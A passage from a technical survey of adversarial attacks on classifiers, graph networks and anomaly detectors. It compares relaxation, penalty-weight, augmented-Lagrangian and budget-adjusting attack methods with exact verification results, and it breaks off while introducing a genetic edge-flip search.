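When the search rounds with a step at one half instead of random draws, the same error can stop it or keep it from settling. If $a = -2$ and $c = 3$, the flip gains 1, but the slope at 0 is −2, so a search that starts without the flip never makes it. If $a = 4$ and $c = -5$, the flip loses 1, but the slope is 4 without the flip and −6 with it. The hidden value therefore moves back and forth across one half, and the search makes and undoes the flip indefinitely.

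If $F$ is linear in each entry, the slope equals the effect of one flip with the others fixed. It doesn't measure joint effects, such as those of two flips that work only together.

### BinarizedAttack

*BinarizedAttack* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2021) uses hidden values to attack OddBall, which looks for suspicious nodes in a graph. For each node, OddBall counts the neighbours and the edges among the node and its neighbours. In a typical graph, the logarithms of these two counts lie near a straight line when plotted against each other. A node far from the line gets a high anomaly score. This happens when its neighbours are almost unconnected, as in a star, or when nearly all of them are connected to each other.

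The attacker picks some high-scoring target nodes and flips at most $B$ edges to minimise their total score. The flips also change the fitted line, so this is a poisoning attack. Because the line is fitted by least squares, it can be calculated with a formula for any graph, and Zhu and colleagues can take gradients through the fit without retraining in a loop. They search with a simplified score, the squared difference between the actual and predicted number of edges, and report results for the original score.

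Each pair of nodes has a hidden value between 0 and 1 and a discrete variable, which is −1 for a flip and +1 for no change. The forward pass computes the loss on a graph where each pair is either flipped or unchanged. The backward pass sends the gradient to the hidden values, which the attack clips to the allowed range after every step.

An absolute-value penalty replaces the budget during the search:

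$$\min_{s}\; \text{loss}\big(u(s)\big) + \lambda \sum_i |s_i|.$$

The hidden values are never negative, so the penalty is $\lambda$ times their sum. Every step lowers each positive hidden value by an amount proportional to $\lambda$, unless the gradient of the loss outweighs it. The penalty favours attacks with few flips, but it is not proportional to the number of flips. A hidden value of 0.4 adds $0.4\lambda$ and makes no flip, while one of 0.6 adds $0.6\lambda$ and makes one. Zhu and colleagues run the search with several values of $\lambda$ and, for each budget, choose the solution with the lowest loss among those with the right number of flips. The loss is already computed on a real graph, so the solution needs no rounding.

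They compare this with two simpler attacks. Greedy flipping computes the gradient for every pair, flips the most promising one, and repeats this until it has used the whole budget, never reversing a flip. The other attack relaxes the edges to fractional values, optimises them until they converge, and then flips the $B$ pairs that changed most.

The tests use two synthetic graphs and samples from three real networks, all with about 1,000 nodes. The attacker has 10 or 30 targets, drawn from the 50 nodes with the highest anomaly scores. It changes less than 2% of the edges for 10 targets and less than 5% for 30. BinarizedAttack and greedy flipping both cut the total anomaly score by up to 90%. Solving the relaxed problem and rounding only at the end doesn't lower the score much in several cases.

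BinarizedAttack has the best results throughout, but its lead over greedy flipping is small at low budgets and grows with the budget. In one test where the attacker changes 2.77% of the edges, the lead reaches 13.32%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the greedy method being short-sighted. It takes only $B$ steps and can't undo an early mistake, while BinarizedAttack can keep revising its choices for as long as the search runs.

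*From Bi-Level to One-Level* (2022), an extended study by the same group, also attacks a simplified graph network that learns to detect anomalies from labelled examples. The study replaces the network's training with a regression formula so that gradients can again pass through it. It measures detection by AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random anomalous node above a random normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On Citeseer, BinarizedAttack lowers the AUC to about 0.5 when it changes around 30% of the edges. The AUC under BinarizedAttack is up to 0.15 lower than under greedy flipping on Citeseer, and up to 0.08 lower on Cora.

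These experiments support evaluating whole flips during the search, but they test a weak form of relaxation. The relaxed attack applies the budget only when it picks the final flips, so the search can spread its effect over many small changes that are then discarded. Xu and colleagues' attack keeps the fractional flips within the budget at every step and tests 20 random draws at the end. Zhu and colleagues do not include such an attack, so their relaxed baseline may fail as much because of how it handles the budget as because it uses fractional edges.

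## How should the penalty weight be chosen?

An attacker using BinarizedAttack has to try several values of λ, because the penalty does not directly control the number of flips. Many other attacks also use a weight to balance attack value against the size of the perturbation. With a poor weight, even a good search can return a weak attack or none.

### Why no single value works

If λ, the penalty per unit of budget used, is too small, the search can return more flips than the budget allows, and the attacker then has to decide which ones to drop. If λ is too large, the penalty for each flip outweighs its benefit to the attack, so the attack makes no flips.

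Whether a penalty weight is large depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 10 changes no prediction, but each flip then lowers the margin by 10 times as much. In the three-flip example, the penalty weight at which flip A stops being worthwhile rises from 1.6 to 16. The scale can differ even more between real networks. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) compared an ordinary network with one trained by defensive distillation, a defence that makes a network more confident in its predictions. The absolute values of the scores added up to 5.8 on average for the ordinary network and 482 for the distilled one.

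The best weight also varies between inputs. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) reports the best weight for each image when Carlini and Wagner's attack is run on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In this attack, the weight multiplies the attack loss instead of the size of the change, so it corresponds to 1/λ. The best weights ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of about 65,000, and were often higher for networks trained on attacked images.

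### What a sweep of λ misses

An attacker can test many values of λ, but in the example with flips A, B and C and a budget of 8, this produces only four attacks. The attacker makes no flips when λ is above 1.75, flips only B between about 1.67 and 1.75, flips B and C between 1.6 and about 1.67, and flips all three below 1.6. The best of these within the budget is B and C. No value of λ produces the optimum, which is A and C.

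Plotting the eight subsets with cost on the horizontal axis and value on the vertical axis shows why. For a given λ, all attacks with the same value of $F(s) - \lambda c(s)$ lie on a line of slope λ. The best attack is the first point that such a line touches as it moves down from above. This can only be a corner of the upper edge of the points' convex hull, or any point along one of its sides if there is a tie. The corners are $(0, 0)$, $(4, 7)$, $(7, 12)$ and $(12, 20)$. A with C is at $(8, 13)$, which is 0.6 below the edge's height of 13.6 at that cost, and this distance is the duality gap.

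When the effects of $n$ flips add up, lowering λ adds flips to the attack one at a time, in order of value per unit of budget. A sweep over λ therefore finds at most $n + 1$ of the $2^n$ possible attacks, apart from ties. If all flips use the same amount of budget, the sweep still finds the best attack of each size, because the best attack with $k$ flips consists of the $k$ most valuable ones.

Interactions between flips can create gaps even when all flips count equally toward the budget. Suppose either of two flips lowers the margin by 1 on its own, but both together lower it by 5. As λ falls below 2.5, the solution jumps from no flips to both. No λ selects exactly one flip, so an attacker with a budget of one flip finds nothing, although either flip would lower the margin.

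### Charging only for overspending

The Lagrangian term $-\lambda(c(s) - b)$ is positive for an attack that leaves part of the budget unspent. At $\lambda = 1.6$, B with C gains 1.6 for its unused unit and reaches 13.6, while A with C stays at 13. A violation penalty removes this reward:

$$\max_{s}\; F(s) - \beta \max\big(0,\; c(s) - b\big).$$

Attacks within the budget now keep their ordinary values. Flipping A and B exceeds the budget by one unit and scores $15 - \beta$, while flipping all three exceeds it by four and scores $20 - 4\beta$. Once β is above 2, flipping A and C scores highest.

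| Weight per unit | Lagrangian, whole flips | Violation penalty, whole flips | Violation penalty, fractional flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 1.65 | B, C | A, B, C | B, C and a fifth of A |
| 1.7 | B | A, B | B, C and a fifth of A |
| 1.8 | none | A, B | B, C and a fifth of A |
| 2.1 | none | A, C | B, C and a fifth of A |

With fractional flips, a penalty weight β above 1.6 keeps the attack within the budget, because each unit beyond the budget gains the attacker only 1.6. The solution is then the relaxed optimum, with a value of 13.6. Raising β further doesn't change this solution, because it incurs no penalty. The violation penalty closes the duality gap for whole flips but doesn't change the integrality gap of the relaxed problem.

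### Exact penalties

A penalty is exact if the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one at some finite weight. For a finite set of attacks, a violation penalty is always exact. If $F_S$ is the value of the best allowed attack, the weight only has to satisfy

$$\beta \;>\; \max_{c(s) > b}\; \frac{F(s) - F_S}{c(s) - b}.$$

In the example, the ratio is $2/1 = 2$ for A with B and $7/4 = 1.75$ for all three flips. The attacker doesn't know $F_S$ in advance but can often use a safe upper bound. If costs and budget are whole numbers, every violation is at least one unit, so any β above the difference between the highest and lowest possible attack values is large enough. For a relaxed problem with a concave attack value and linear constraints, the threshold is the optimal Lagrange multiplier, which is 1.6 here.

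An exact penalty makes the problem harder to solve. The Lagrangian penalizes each flip separately, so if the flips' effects are additive, the attacker can decide on each flip independently. The violation penalty depends on the total cost of the flips, so each decision again depends on the others.

A weight far above the threshold also disrupts a gradient search. Suppose $\beta = 100$, the step size is 0.01, and the search over fractional flips starts at zero. Each step raises A, B and C by 0.08, 0.07 and 0.05, and after ten steps the cost is 8.3, which exceeds the budget. The penalty then adds −500, −400 and −300 to the derivatives, so the next step sends all three flips back to 0, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. With $\beta = 2.1$, a step taken when the cost is over budget lowers each flip by only 0.013 to 0.025, and the search slowly approaches the relaxed optimum.

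Squaring the violation makes the penalty smooth but no longer exact. Suppose the penalty subtracts $\frac{\rho}{2}e^2$ from the relaxed attack value, where $e = c(s) - b$ is the violation. Just above the budget, the attacker gains 1.6 per unit, so it maximises $1.6e - \frac{\rho}{2}e^2$ by choosing $e = 1.6/\rho$, which is above zero for every finite weight $\rho$. At $\rho = 10$, the attack exceeds the budget by 0.16 units.

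An augmented Lagrangian corrects this by subtracting both $\lambda e$ and $\frac{\rho}{2}e^2$. After each solution, the attacker updates the multiplier with

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \rho e.$$

With $\lambda$ starting at 0 and $\rho = 10$, the first update gives $\lambda = 10 \times 0.16 = 1.6$, the correct multiplier. The next solution meets the budget exactly, so $\rho$ does not need to increase.

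When the attacker may leave part of the budget unspent, the usual version replaces $e$ in both terms with $\max(e, -\lambda/\rho)$, which limits the reward for unused units. This version can find A with C, which scores 13 when $\lambda = 1.6$ and $\rho = 2$, while B with C scores 12.64 and A with B scores 12.4. But the squared term links the flips, so the attacker again has to solve the harder problem.

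### A constant on the attack loss

Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest change δ that makes a network assign an image $x$ to a chosen class $t$. Write $Z_i$ for the network's score for class $i$ and $D(\delta)$ for the size of the change. They minimise

$$D(\delta) + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f = \max\Big(0,\; \max_{i \neq t} Z_i - Z_t\Big).$$

The loss $f$ becomes 0 as soon as the attack succeeds, so it penalizes violations of the requirement that the network choose class $t$.

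The same construction also finds the successful attack that uses the fewest units in the three-flip example when the margin starts at 7.5. That attack is A alone, which uses 5 units. Minimising the units used plus $c$ times any positive margin that remains gives A for every $c$ above 2. If the objective also rewarded the attacker for pushing the margin below zero, raising $c$ would change the solution from B, which fails, to B with C, which uses 7 units, and no value of $c$ would give A.

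In theory, any larger constant works just as well, but gradient descent does worse with a large one. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeds with $c$ below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeds, but the changes become larger than necessary, because the first steps reduce $f$ as fast as possible regardless of the distance. They therefore use the smallest $c$ that succeeds. In 70% of cases, the resulting distance is within 5% of the best found with any $c$, and in 98% it is within 30%.

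They find this constant by binary search, lowering $c$ after a success and raising it after a failure. In their comparison of loss functions, they test 20 values of $c$ with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps per image. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues used 9 values and stopped unpromising runs early, but the attack still needed an average of 54,007 gradients per MNIST image.

For some losses, no constant suits the whole search. If the loss uses the probability of the target class, its gradient is close to zero at the original image, where the network is confident. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ there and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest successful image. A constant large enough to start the search is about 500,000 times too large by the end. Scores change almost linearly between these two images, so $f$ uses scores instead of probabilities.

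One of their attacks minimises the number of changed pixels, which makes it partly combinatorial. It first runs the distance attack with every pixel free to change, then freezes the pixel that contributes least to the attack's success, estimated as the pixel's change times its derivative. It repeats these steps until the distance attack fails on the remaining pixels. In each run, $c$ starts at a low value such as $10^{-4}$ and doubles until the attack succeeds. With random target classes, the attack changes an average of 16 pixels on MNIST. JSMA, an earlier greedy method that adds pixels instead of removing them, changes an average of 45 or 56, depending on the version.

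Another attack limits the largest change to any pixel. Penalising only the largest change makes the search alternate between two pixels, because reducing one change leaves the other as the largest. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise the total amount by which changes exceed a limit τ, and lower τ by 10% whenever all changes are within it.

### Updating the weight at every step

A binary search restarts the attack for every constant. Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, avoid this by changing the weights while the attack runs. They minimise

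$$\lambda_1 D(\delta) + \lambda_2 \log\big(1 + e^{\text{margin}}\big), \qquad \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 = 1.$$

After each step, the attacker checks the network's prediction. If it is still correct, the attacker raises $\lambda_2$ to put more weight on changing the prediction in the next step. Otherwise, the attacker lowers $\lambda_2$ to put more weight on shrinking the change to the input. The updates multiply the weights by positive factors and then rescale them to add up to 1, so they never become negative. The attacker keeps the smallest successful change to the input.

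The image update uses the smooth gradient of the logistic loss, but the weight update uses the actual prediction. The two updates therefore follow different objectives, so standard Lagrangian theory does not apply directly. Matyasko and Chau cite a result that guarantees a weaker kind of equilibrium.

When $D$ counts changed pixels, it has no useful gradient. The attack then takes a gradient step of size $t$ on the loss alone, which gives a proposal $a$, and solves

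$$\min_{u}\; \lambda\,\|u\|_0 + \frac{1}{2t}\|u - a\|^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_2},$$

where $\|u\|_0$ is the number of nonzero entries. Keeping an entry adds λ, while removing it adds $a_i^2/2t$. The solution sets every entry smaller than $\sqrt{2\lambda t}$ to 0 and leaves the others unchanged. With $\lambda = 0.08$ and $t = 1$, the threshold is 0.4, so $(0.5,\, 0.3,\, -0.6)$ becomes $(0.5,\, 0,\, -0.6)$. In a colour image, the attack keeps or removes the three colour values of a pixel together.

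This step can erase progress, just as rounding after each step can, because a change that starts at 0 has to pass the threshold in one move. Matyasko and Chau start from random changes and also test smoother substitutes for the pixel count.

Each run takes 500 iterations, and each iteration uses one forward and one backward pass. With 100 random starts and a final 500 iterations of refinement, the attack uses 50,500 forward and 50,500 backward passes per image. With 10 starts, it uses 5,500 of each. Across three image datasets and four ways of measuring the change to the image, the attack produces the lowest average accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations.

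The gains are large when the measure is the number of changed pixels. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, accuracy under attack averages 25.0% with 100 starts and 27.3% with 10, across three networks and five limits on the number of changed pixels. It averages 30.5% under the best competitor, CornerSearch, which samples combinations of promising pixels and uses no gradients. CornerSearch is still the strongest attack in 4 of the 15 combinations of network and limit, by up to 11.5 percentage points.

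### Augmented Lagrangian attacks

A slightly earlier attack, ALMA, adds the second penalty parameter ρ. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) found the textbook method too slow because it nearly solves the whole problem each time before it updates the multiplier. ALMA instead updates the multiplier after every gradient step.

To remove the scale of the scores, the attack divides the margin by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all scores by 10 then has no effect. Let $y$ be this scaled margin, and let μ be the multiplier on the requirement that $y$ be negative. ALMA adds a penalty $P(y)$ to the distance, with slope

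$$P'(y) = \begin{cases} \mu + 2\mu\rho y + \tfrac12\rho^2y^2 & \text{if } y \ge 0,\\[2pt] \mu/(1-\rho y)^2 & \text{if } y < 0. \end{cases}$$

The slope is μ at the decision boundary, higher while the attack is failing and lower once it succeeds. The textbook update makes this slope the new multiplier. Doing that at every step produces sudden spikes, so ALMA uses a moving average:

$$\mu \leftarrow \alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)P'(y).$$

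With $\mu = \rho = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, the penalty function has a slope of 2.125 for a failing attack at $y = 0.5$, which raises $\mu$ to 1.11. For a successful attack at $y = -0.5$, the slope is 0.44 and $\mu$ falls to 0.94. In one MNIST example, smoothing the updates to $\mu$ in this way reduces the norm of the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71.

The other parameter, ρ, changes less often. Every 10 steps, it rises by 20% if the attack has never succeeded and $y$ has not fallen by at least 5%.

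When minimizing Euclidean distance with 1,000 forward and backward passes, ALMA succeeds on every test image in all three datasets. On ImageNet, its median distance is 0.35, compared with 0.57 for Carlini and Wagner's attack with about 7,200 passes. On CIFAR-10, the distances are much closer, at 0.38 for ALMA and 0.40 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. With only 100 passes, ALMA reaches 0.38 on ImageNet and 0.40 on CIFAR-10. ALMA's main advantage on CIFAR-10 is therefore speed, while on ImageNet it also makes clearly smaller changes to the images.

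### Several constraints

Attacks on tabular data often have to obey rules that link features. For instance, a change to a loan application should keep the debt-to-income ratio plausible. A single penalty weight works poorly when the rules have different units, because a violation of 0.1 may be serious for a ratio but trivial for an amount of money.

Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, give every rule $g_j(x) \le b_j$ its own multiplier $\lambda_j$ and penalty weight $\rho_j$. The requirement that the classifier make a mistake has its own pair as well. After each gradient step on the features, the update is

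$$\lambda_j \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\; \lambda_j + \rho_j\,(g_j(x) - b_j)\big\}.$$

With $\lambda_j = 0.5$ and $\rho_j = 1$, breaking a rule by 0.2 raises its multiplier to 0.7, while satisfying it with 0.3 to spare lowers the multiplier to 0.2. At regular intervals, the attack also multiplies the penalty weight $\rho_j$ by a fixed factor for each rule that is still broken. The attack caps these weights, for example at 10,000, because very large penalties make the search unstable.

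The tests cover loan applications, network traffic, medical devices and two water systems. The attack takes one gradient step per iteration. Its main competitor, MoEvA2, is an evolutionary search that keeps a population of candidate attacks and creates new ones by combining and altering them.

| Dataset | Multipliers, 300 iterations (%) | MoEvA2, 300 iterations (%) | Multipliers, 625 iterations (%) | MoEvA2, 625 iterations and larger population (%) |
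|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 45.2 | 19.4 | 56.6 | 69.4 |
| Network traffic | 83.8 | 63.4 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| Medical devices | 97.8 | 95.2 | 97.4 | 97.0 |
| Water treatment | 91.2 | 89.0 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| Water distribution | 25.6 | 3.8 | 28.8 | 28.0 |

The figures are success rates, and an attack counts as a success only if it obeys all the rules. An ordinary projected gradient attack that ignores the rules succeeds on at most 32.8% of inputs in any of the datasets.

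With 300 iterations, the multiplier attack outperforms MoEvA2 on every dataset. With ten times the population and more iterations, MoEvA2 overtakes it on the loan and network traffic data and almost matches it on the other datasets. But this larger search is much slower. On the loan data, one iteration takes about 2 seconds, compared with a third of a second for the multiplier attack. On the other datasets, it takes more than 70 times as long as the multiplier attack.

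Earlier work in robustness testing also used separate multipliers. *On Certifying Non-uniform Bound against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses an augmented Lagrangian with one multiplier for each wrong class to find the largest region around an input in which the network provably keeps its prediction.

### From continuous changes to flips

Almost all of these results come from continuous changes to pixels or numerical features. Attacks that count changed pixels are partly discrete, but they can still set each chosen pixel to any brightness, whereas an edge flip can only add or remove an edge.

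With continuous changes, a slightly larger constant usually gives a slightly larger perturbation, so the smallest successful constant leaves the image just past the decision boundary. With flips, the solution can jump, as in the three-flip example, where a tiny change in λ around 1.6 raises the cost from 7 to 12. The finding that the smallest successful constant usually gives a distance within 5% of the best may therefore not hold for flips.

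The step-by-step updates have a related problem. A multiplier stops changing when the attack meets its constraint exactly, but whole flips rarely bring the margin to exactly zero or use up the budget exactly. This is why the subgradient method with a fixed step cycled through 1, 1.4 and 1.8. Fractional flips can meet the constraint exactly, but the attack may fail after rounding. If it does, an update based on the fractional flips lowers the multiplier too early.

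The saving in model evaluations is more likely to carry over from pixels to edges. It comes from adjusting the weight during one run instead of restarting for each value, which works the same way for both.

### Adjusting the budget instead

The projected gradient attack of Xu and colleagues needs no penalty weight. At each step, it computes a new projection multiplier $\mu$ so that the flips fit the budget. In the three-flip example with a step size of 0.2, the search converges to $(0.2,\, 1,\, 1)$, where $\mu = 0.32$ at each projection. Dividing this $\mu$ by the step size gives 1.6, the best Lagrange multiplier.

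An attacker who wants the smallest successful change still has to find the right budget. The DDN attack, which Bonnet and colleagues adapted to whole-number pixels, does this during the search. With ε as the limit on the Euclidean length of the change, the update after each step is

$$\varepsilon \leftarrow (1+\gamma)\,\varepsilon \;\text{ after a failure}, \qquad \varepsilon \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon \;\text{ after a success}.$$

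With $\gamma = 0.05$, a failure followed by a success multiplies ε by $1.05 \times 0.95 = 0.9975$, so the limit shrinks slightly as the search moves back and forth across the boundary. The scale of the loss affects neither the limit, because the update uses only the prediction, nor the steps, because the attack gives every gradient the same length.

On MNIST, Rony and colleagues found that DDN with 100 gradients comes within 5% of the average distance that Carlini and Wagner's attack reaches with 54,007. On ImageNet, DDN with 300 gradients succeeds on every image at an average distance of 0.37, compared with 0.47 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. With 100 gradients per image, DDN takes about 10 minutes to attack 1,000 ImageNet images and fails on 0.4% of them, while Carlini and Wagner's attack takes over 35 hours.

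A later method, FMN, extends the idea to other distances. Rony and colleagues compared it with ALMA on ImageNet, measuring distance as the sum of the absolute changes and giving each attack 1,000 passes. FMN had a lower median distance (7.58 against 12.10), but it succeeded on only 93.9% of images, while ALMA succeeded on all of them.

Zhang and colleagues apply budget adjustment to whole edge flips. Their attack on a single node takes a gradient step on the fractional flips. To enforce the current budget of Δ flips, it then subtracts the (Δ + 1)-th largest entry from every entry and clips the results, which leaves at most Δ positive entries. With a budget of 2, for example, $(0.9,\, 0.6,\, 0.5,\, 0.1)$ becomes $(0.4,\, 0.1,\, 0,\, 0)$. The attack then turns every positive entry into a whole flip and tests the resulting graph. The projection of Xu and colleagues instead limits the sum of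 the entries, so it can leave many more of them positive.

If the discrete attack succeeds, the budget falls, and if it fails, the budget rises:

$$\Delta \leftarrow \min\{\Delta - 1,\; (1-\gamma)\Delta\} \;\text{ after a success}, \qquad \Delta \leftarrow \max\{\Delta + 1,\; (1+\gamma)\Delta\} \;\text{ after a failure}.$$

Small budgets change by at least one flip at a time, and large budgets change faster. Before it starts, the attack also tries one step towards each wrong class, because the class with the second-highest score is not always the easiest to reach. The attack usually converges in fewer than 200 iterations.

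Adjusting the budget avoids the gaps in a sweep of λ, but it doesn't avoid the loss from rounding. Suppose the margin in the three-flip example starts at 7.5, so that A alone would succeed with a budget of 5. The relaxed solution at that budget is all of B and a third of C. Rounding down leaves only B, which fails, so the attacker wrongly concludes that the budget is too small.

Zhang and colleagues attack 250 nodes in each of four networks and count the flips needed to change every prediction. On Cora, their attack on an ordinary graph convolutional network needs 330 flips in total, while the best greedy attack needs 357. A projected gradient attack whose budget equals each node's number of neighbours uses 779 flips and still fails on 8 nodes. Their lead over greedy attacks on Cora is larger for APPNP, a graph network that keeps more of each node's own features, with 507 flips against 679.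 On PubMed, a greedy attack does slightly better on two of the three models, with 359 flips against their 364 on one and 514 against 527 on the other.

Zhang and colleagues' attack uses 330 flips for 250 Cora nodes, so most nodes need only one flip and a greedy attack has few chances to make a mistake that matters. To test the budget rule, they replace it and the projected gradient steps with a greedy search. The total rises from 330 to 385 on Cora, but only from 348 to 357 on PubMed. They do not compare their method with a penalty attack that updates its weight during the search, so it is unclear whether adjusting the budget or adjusting the penalty weight works better for edge flips.

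## Do relaxation attacks find the strongest perturbations?

Relaxation attacks often fail to find the strongest perturbations. Comparing two attacks on the same model shows which is stronger, but a third may be stronger than both. To measure how much an attack misses, researchers need the true optimum, which exact solvers can compute for some small or specially designed networks.

### Exact attacks on binarized networks

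In *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018) study image classifiers whose weights are all +1 or −1 and whose hidden neurons output only +1 or −1. The attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, and maximises the score of a chosen wrong class minus the score of the predicted class. The pixel changes are continuous, but the neurons' outputs are discrete, so this difference jumps when neurons switch output.

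They write this as a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program where some variables must be whole numbers. Every hidden neuron gets a variable $h$, which is 1 if the neuron's weighted input $a$ is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. If $a$ always lies between a negative number $L$ and a positive number $U$, two linear constraints are enough:

$$a \le U h, \qquad a \ge L(1-h).$$

Setting $h = 1$ forces $a$ to lie between 0 and $U$, and setting $h = 0$ forces it to lie between $L$ and 0. The neuron then passes $2h - 1$ to the next layer.

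An exact solver starts with the linear programming relaxation, in which each $h$ may take any value between 0 and 1, and then progressively fixes these variables to 0 or 1. This relaxation is loose. With $L = -4$ and $U = 6$, a neuron with $a = -2$ must output −1, but the relaxed constraints allow any $h$ from 0 to 0.5, and so any output from −1 to 0. Khalil and colleagues think this looseness largely explains why the solver slows down so quickly. On a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and ε = 0.01, the solver finds the optimum for every test image, in 27 seconds on average. With 200 neurons per layer the average is 777 seconds, and with larger ε most runs reach the 30-minute limit.

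The network's gradient is 0 wherever it exists, so the gradient attack in this comparison replaces each neuron's step from −1 to +1 with a ramp and follows the gradient of the resulting network. In one small network, varying a single pixel changes the ramp version's scores quite differently from the true scores. On the networks where the solver finishes, the gradient attack changes fewer predictions than the optimal attack, and Khalil and colleagues conclude that such attacks are often far from optimal.

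### Working backwards through the layers

Their own attack, integer propagation (IProp), avoids both the ramp and the full program by solving one layer at a time. The attack value is linear in the outputs of the last hidden layer, so the ideal output of each neuron there is +1 if its weight towards the target class exceeds its weight towards the predicted class, and −1 if it is smaller. If the weights are equal, the neuron's output doesn't affect the attack value.

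Usually no allowed change to the image produces all the ideal outputs. Each iteration of IProp therefore keeps as goals the neurons whose outputs are already ideal and adds a few others at random. It looks for outputs of the previous layer that meet as many of these goals as possible, makes those outputs the goals for the layer before, and continues back to the image, where it solves for pixel changes of at most ε. If several solutions meet the same number of goals, it takes the one closest to the current outputs, which is probably easier to reach. It then runs the altered image through the real network and keeps the image only if the attack value rises.

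Each layer's problem is still NP-hard, but a solver takes only a few seconds for layers of 100 to 500 neurons. The number of new goals starts at 5% of the layer's width and halves after five iterations without progress.

IProp is a local search and is not guaranteed to find the optimum. With three minutes per image, its success rate is close to the exact solver's on small networks with small ε, and it beats the gradient attack on nearly all the networks tested, which have up to 500 neurons per layer or up to five layers. The gradient attack improves little after about 30 seconds, and IProp typically overtakes it a few seconds later. Starting IProp from the result of a five-second gradient attack can raise its success rate considerably, so the relaxed search is useful even where it is much weaker than the best attack.

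### How many attacks a gradient search misses

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, measure the gap for larger networks. They express the existence of an attack as a Boolean satisfiability problem, which asks whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold together. Each binarized neuron becomes a condition of the form "at least $k$ of these inputs are on", and they extend a standard solver to handle such conditions directly. They also train the networks to have few nonzero weights and small values of $k$. The solver can then determine whether an attack exists for every test image, in under 0.2 seconds on average.

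These networks round the pixels before processing them. With a rounding step of twice ε, the attacker can usually choose between only two levels for each pixel, which makes the attack on the input combinatorial. The table gives accuracy for the smaller of the two convolutional networks. The last column, calculated from the other three, is the share of attackable images on which the gradient attack succeeds.

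| Dataset and ε | No attack (%) | Gradient attack (%) | Strongest attack (%) | Attackable images found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.4 | 93.5 | 89.3 | 49 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.3 | 80.7 | 66.4 | 49 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 26.1 | 63 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 37.8 | 24.6 | 18.9 | 70 |

For the larger network, the share ranges from 34% to 69%. A tester who relied on the gradient attack would miss roughly one third to two thirds of the vulnerable images.

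The error can also reverse a comparison between models. Jia and Rinard train the larger network on CIFAR-10 with different substitutes for the missing derivative of the step, and attack each version using the substitute it was trained with. Accuracy under this gradient attack is 25.0% with one substitute and 24.7% with another whose steepness adapts during training. Under the strongest attack, accuracy is 14.7% for the first version and 20.1% for the second, so the second is clearly more robust even though it looked slightly worse under the gradient attack.

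Ordinary ReLU networks have usable gradients, and the gap tends to be smaller. Jia and Rinard cite exact results for ReLU networks of the same design. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, the small network's accuracy is 95.1% under the gradient attack, and the exact method confirms 94.3%. With ε = 0.3, the figures are 92.1% and 80.7%, and the solver leaves 1% of images undecided. At ε = 0.3, then, the gradient attack misses a successful perturbation on at least 10% of all test images.

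A local search can also come very close to the optimum. GAMS's *Speed vs. Guarantees* (2025), an article from a company that sells optimisation software, attacks one MNIST digit on 30 small ReLU networks. The exact method uses a binary variable for each ReLU. The local method describes a ReLU with input $t$ and output $y$ by the conditions $y \ge 0$, $y \ge t$ and $y(y - t) = 0$, which are equally exact, but the solver can stop at a local minimum of the margin. On all 23 networks where the exact solver finishes, the local solver correctly decides whether an attack exists, and on 11 of them it reaches the same margin to five decimal places. The local solver's median time over all 30 networks is 0.23 seconds, compared with 12.1 seconds for the exact solver.

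On the other seven networks, the exact solver stops at its 4,000-second limit. The local solver finds attacks on three networks where the exact solver has found none by then, and misses one that the exact solver has found. Restarting the local solver from different points finds an attack on the second try.

### Exact search over edges and labels

For edge flips, *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) assigns a binary variable to each edge that the attacker may change. The solver starts with the network's last layer and lets the outputs of earlier layers take any values within known ranges. If no misclassification is possible, the node is robust and the solver can stop. Otherwise it adds the previous layer and tries again. When the attacker can delete up to two edges, the solver settles every node of Cora within 40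 seconds and every node of Citeseer within 120.

Edge additions are harder, because far more edges are missing than present. Liu and colleagues allow only a sample of the possible additions, since the computation grows quickly with the number of edges that can change. They compare runtime with another exact verifier, so the comparison doesn't measure how much a gradient attack would miss.

Poisoning attacks also involve retraining the model. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) includes retraining in a mixed-integer program with a binary variable for each training label. According to *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), this approach is practical only for two-class problems with about 20 to 40 labels in total.

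These methods cannot handle an attack that flips hundreds of edges in a graph with thousands of nodes. At that scale, the only way to show that gradient attacks do not find the strongest perturbation is to find a stronger one.

### A genetic search over lists of edges

Akhondzadeh and colleagues' EvA is a genetic algorithm that works with whole edge flips throughout. It improves a population of candidate attacks by selection, recombination and random changes. Each candidate is a list of edges to flip, with only as many places as the budget allows, so it cannot exceed the budget. Memory use grows with the budget and the population size rather than with the number of node pairs.

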